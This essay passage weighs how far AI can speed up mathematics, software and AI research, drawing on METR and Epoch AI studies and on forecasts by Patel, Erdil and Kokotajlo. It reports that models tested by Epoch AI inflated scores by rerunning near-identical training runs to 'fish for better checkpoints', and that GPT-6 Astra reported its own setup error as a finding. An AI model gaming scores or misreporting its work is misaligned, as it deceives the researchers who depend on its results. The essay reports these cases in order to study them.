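The next table applies the calculation to three kinds of work. The way each 100-day project is divided is a rough guess, chosen to show how the answer depends on it. "Checking" includes running any experiment the idea needs.

| | Mathematical proof | Software | Physical experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 80 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| Passing on | 15 days | 20 days | 10 days |
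| Checking | 4 days | 25 days | 60 days |
| Integrating | 1 day | 15 days | 10 days |
| Speed-up from free copying | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Speed-up if finding is also 20 times faster | 11 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |

Effortless copying alone speeds up improvement only a little in any column. The total speedup varies by field because the steps that remain once finding is fast take different amounts of time. In mathematics they take almost none, since agents can search for a proof in parallel and a computer can check the result without waiting for events in the world. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and checked the proof in under five days.

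The figures in the table treat a project as finished once the proof is correct, but many mathematicians want more than a correct proof. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) describes a scenario in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, yet mathematical progress stalls. Litt doesn't predict this, but points out that an explosion of mathematical output has already begun. If progress means that people understand more, people have to read this output, and integration could become the slowest stage.

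In software, the evidence already fits the middle column better than the first. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised the number of commits far more than the number of releases.

The best figure for AI research itself comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI use probably explained most of the acceleration. Doubling the speed is equivalent to eliminating the time taken by half the cycle. But METR's figure covers everything AI does at the company, including writing code and running experiments, so it doesn't measure how much copying alone contributes.

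Work that depends on physical experiments is the hardest to speed up, because the experiments often have to happen in order. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many copies of an AI system are working on the problem. A thousand laboratories can run a thousand trials at once, but a second round that builds on the first can't start until the first has produced results.

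An operator can sometimes save time by running more experiments at once. Suppose a manufacturing process has five steps, each with ten possible settings, and every test takes a year. Researchers who test all ten settings for one step each year need five years and 50 tests. Testing every combination at once would take only one year, but it would require 10⁵ = 100,000 tests. AI copies can plan all of those at negligible cost, but the materials and equipment still cost money. An accurate simulation would remove much of the problem, if researchers knew enough about the process to build one.

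Economics shows how much AI can do once the data exist. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes running a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 published articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, sped up a calculation more than tenfold for 496, and developed a new extension for 923. A flagged discrepancy may be trivial, and none of this work collects new data. An economist who wants to know how a tax cut affects people's savings over ten years still has to wait for most of those years to pass.

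### Are there enough new ideas?

A faster cycle of sharing still needs new discoveries to share. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a new training method. The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to devise a method that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch AI compared their gains with SDPO's.

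GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come mostly from earlier techniques. Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A shared library that accepted such reports would fill up with methods that don't work.

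GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither fully matched the original. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, had several bad results and gave up. This suggests that copying an idea into a model's weights isn't always enough for the model to get the idea's full benefit. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

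The test probably makes the models look worse than they should, because it compares them with SDPO, an invention that worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to improve training don't. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and see how often they matched SDPO. The test also covers only one invention, and Epoch AI plans to repeat it with others.

Other tests of open-ended work suggest the same. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results.

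*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI sets for its own staff. They did better on clearly defined jobs such as data analysis than on jobs that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. Newer models that Hong tested in November tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks, rely on their first attempts, and prefer their own work to better work by people.

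This is hard to reconcile with what the same generation of models has done in mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Patel points to hundreds of important results on problems that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to resolve. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open for 167 years. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) refers to that wait in its title.

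AI can achieve a great deal by reusing ideas. Patel thinks it succeeds in mathematics because it is very persistent and can connect ideas from many fields. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description, since it extended an approach that two mathematicians had already developed. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

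Patel then argues that the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians care about conjectures mainly for the theories they lead to, while AI companies will use a training recipe that nobody understands. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier because many of its ingredients already existed. A population of agents that kept trying such combinations might have found it sooner.

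This is plausible, but Epoch AI's test is some evidence against it. The agents had a clear score to improve and plenty of published ideas to combine, and they still failed. One difference from mathematics is that a training run gives a noisy result after hours of expensive computing, whereas a proof checker gives a definite one. An agent can therefore mislead itself or its readers about a small gain in a score, but not about a checked proof. In TasteVal, however, the best model did as well as the best human expert. Its problems were narrower, so the difference between the two results may only reflect how well-defined a research task has to be before current models can do it.

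The limits of what AI can do are also shifting. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as the time to panic. He criticises people who now wait for whatever AI hasn't done yet. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

### What Patel changed their mind about

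Patel's essay on automated firms relied on copying and merging. In another essay in December 2025, he still argued that people underrate the effect of billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). But he expected this to take up to a decade or two, because models couldn't yet learn on the job as people do, and he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

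Patel also expected diminishing returns from copies. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed. Patel suggested that the benefit might follow a power law, in which total learning grows as *n*^α for *n* instances. With α = 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, a thousand times as many instances would learn only about eight times as much.

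A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that some jobs, including AI research, have very long tails of rare but important cases. If an instance has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering such a case, a thousand instances will almost certainly all miss it, but among a million there is a 63% chance that at least one encounters it. If Patel is right about consulting and the reader is right about research, extra copies are worth much more in research. This disagreement is about copying, and a company could investigate it by measuring how performance changes as it pools experience from more instances.

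By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reasons are the speed of progress in mathematics, the evidence that AI already accelerates work at AI companies, and the belief that AI research has plenty of measurable goals. Better copying is not among them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI researchers of this quality would make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. On this view, people don't have to solve continual learning first, because automated researchers could solve it.

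AI models already show signs of progress on learning from experience. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three recent models, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, got much better at one board game by playing it ten times, which no earlier model had managed.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in AI research is turning vague aims into scores that a model can't cheat on. Patel answers that some scores are hard to dispute, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel also cites a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that the data improved mainly through better filtering and computer-generated text. AI researchers can do that work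 without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. Wu's objection still has some force, since both models in Epoch AI's test found a way to inflate their scores.

### Computing power and adoption

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Patel's timetable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main question is whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, which has little to do with copying. Each better AI would have to use those resources more efficiently to build the next, and the process would have to continue through many powers of ten before it ran out. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

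Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept that copying is exact and free and still disagree, because running a copy takes hardware. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a processor running another AI researcher can't also run an experiment. Their views correspond roughly to the two hypothetical research groups from earlier, one whose tools got 2% better with each discovery and one whose discoveries each took 2% longer. Kokotajlo expects the first effect to dominate for a long time, while Erdil doubts that anyone knows whether it will. More hardware might not help much at the moment, though. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026)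 concludes that computing power wasn't the bottleneck for the research agents it tested.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its abilities. A hospital can install a new model in an afternoon, but changing who may prescribe what, who is liable for mistakes and how doctors train takes much longer. Copying helps here only in a limited way, such as when one hospital's working procedure spreads to others that use the same system.

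Their argument is mainly about effects on society, so it doesn't contradict a forecast of rapid progress inside an AI company, which can reorganise far more easily than a health service. The two forecasts conflict only if that progress depends on customers, regulators or outside data.

Adoption can also be slow and then sudden. Hong and colleagues point out that when work meets 65% of the standard, a person still has to find and fix the faults, which uses up much of the time saved. Once a model reliably meets the whole standard, people can hand the job over, as Epoch AI has partly done with basic charts. A company's output could therefore barely change as a model gradually improved, until the model reached that standard. Exact copying would then let every user of the model hand the job over at about the same time.

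Erdil and Kokotajlo have also made predictions that can be checked in 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
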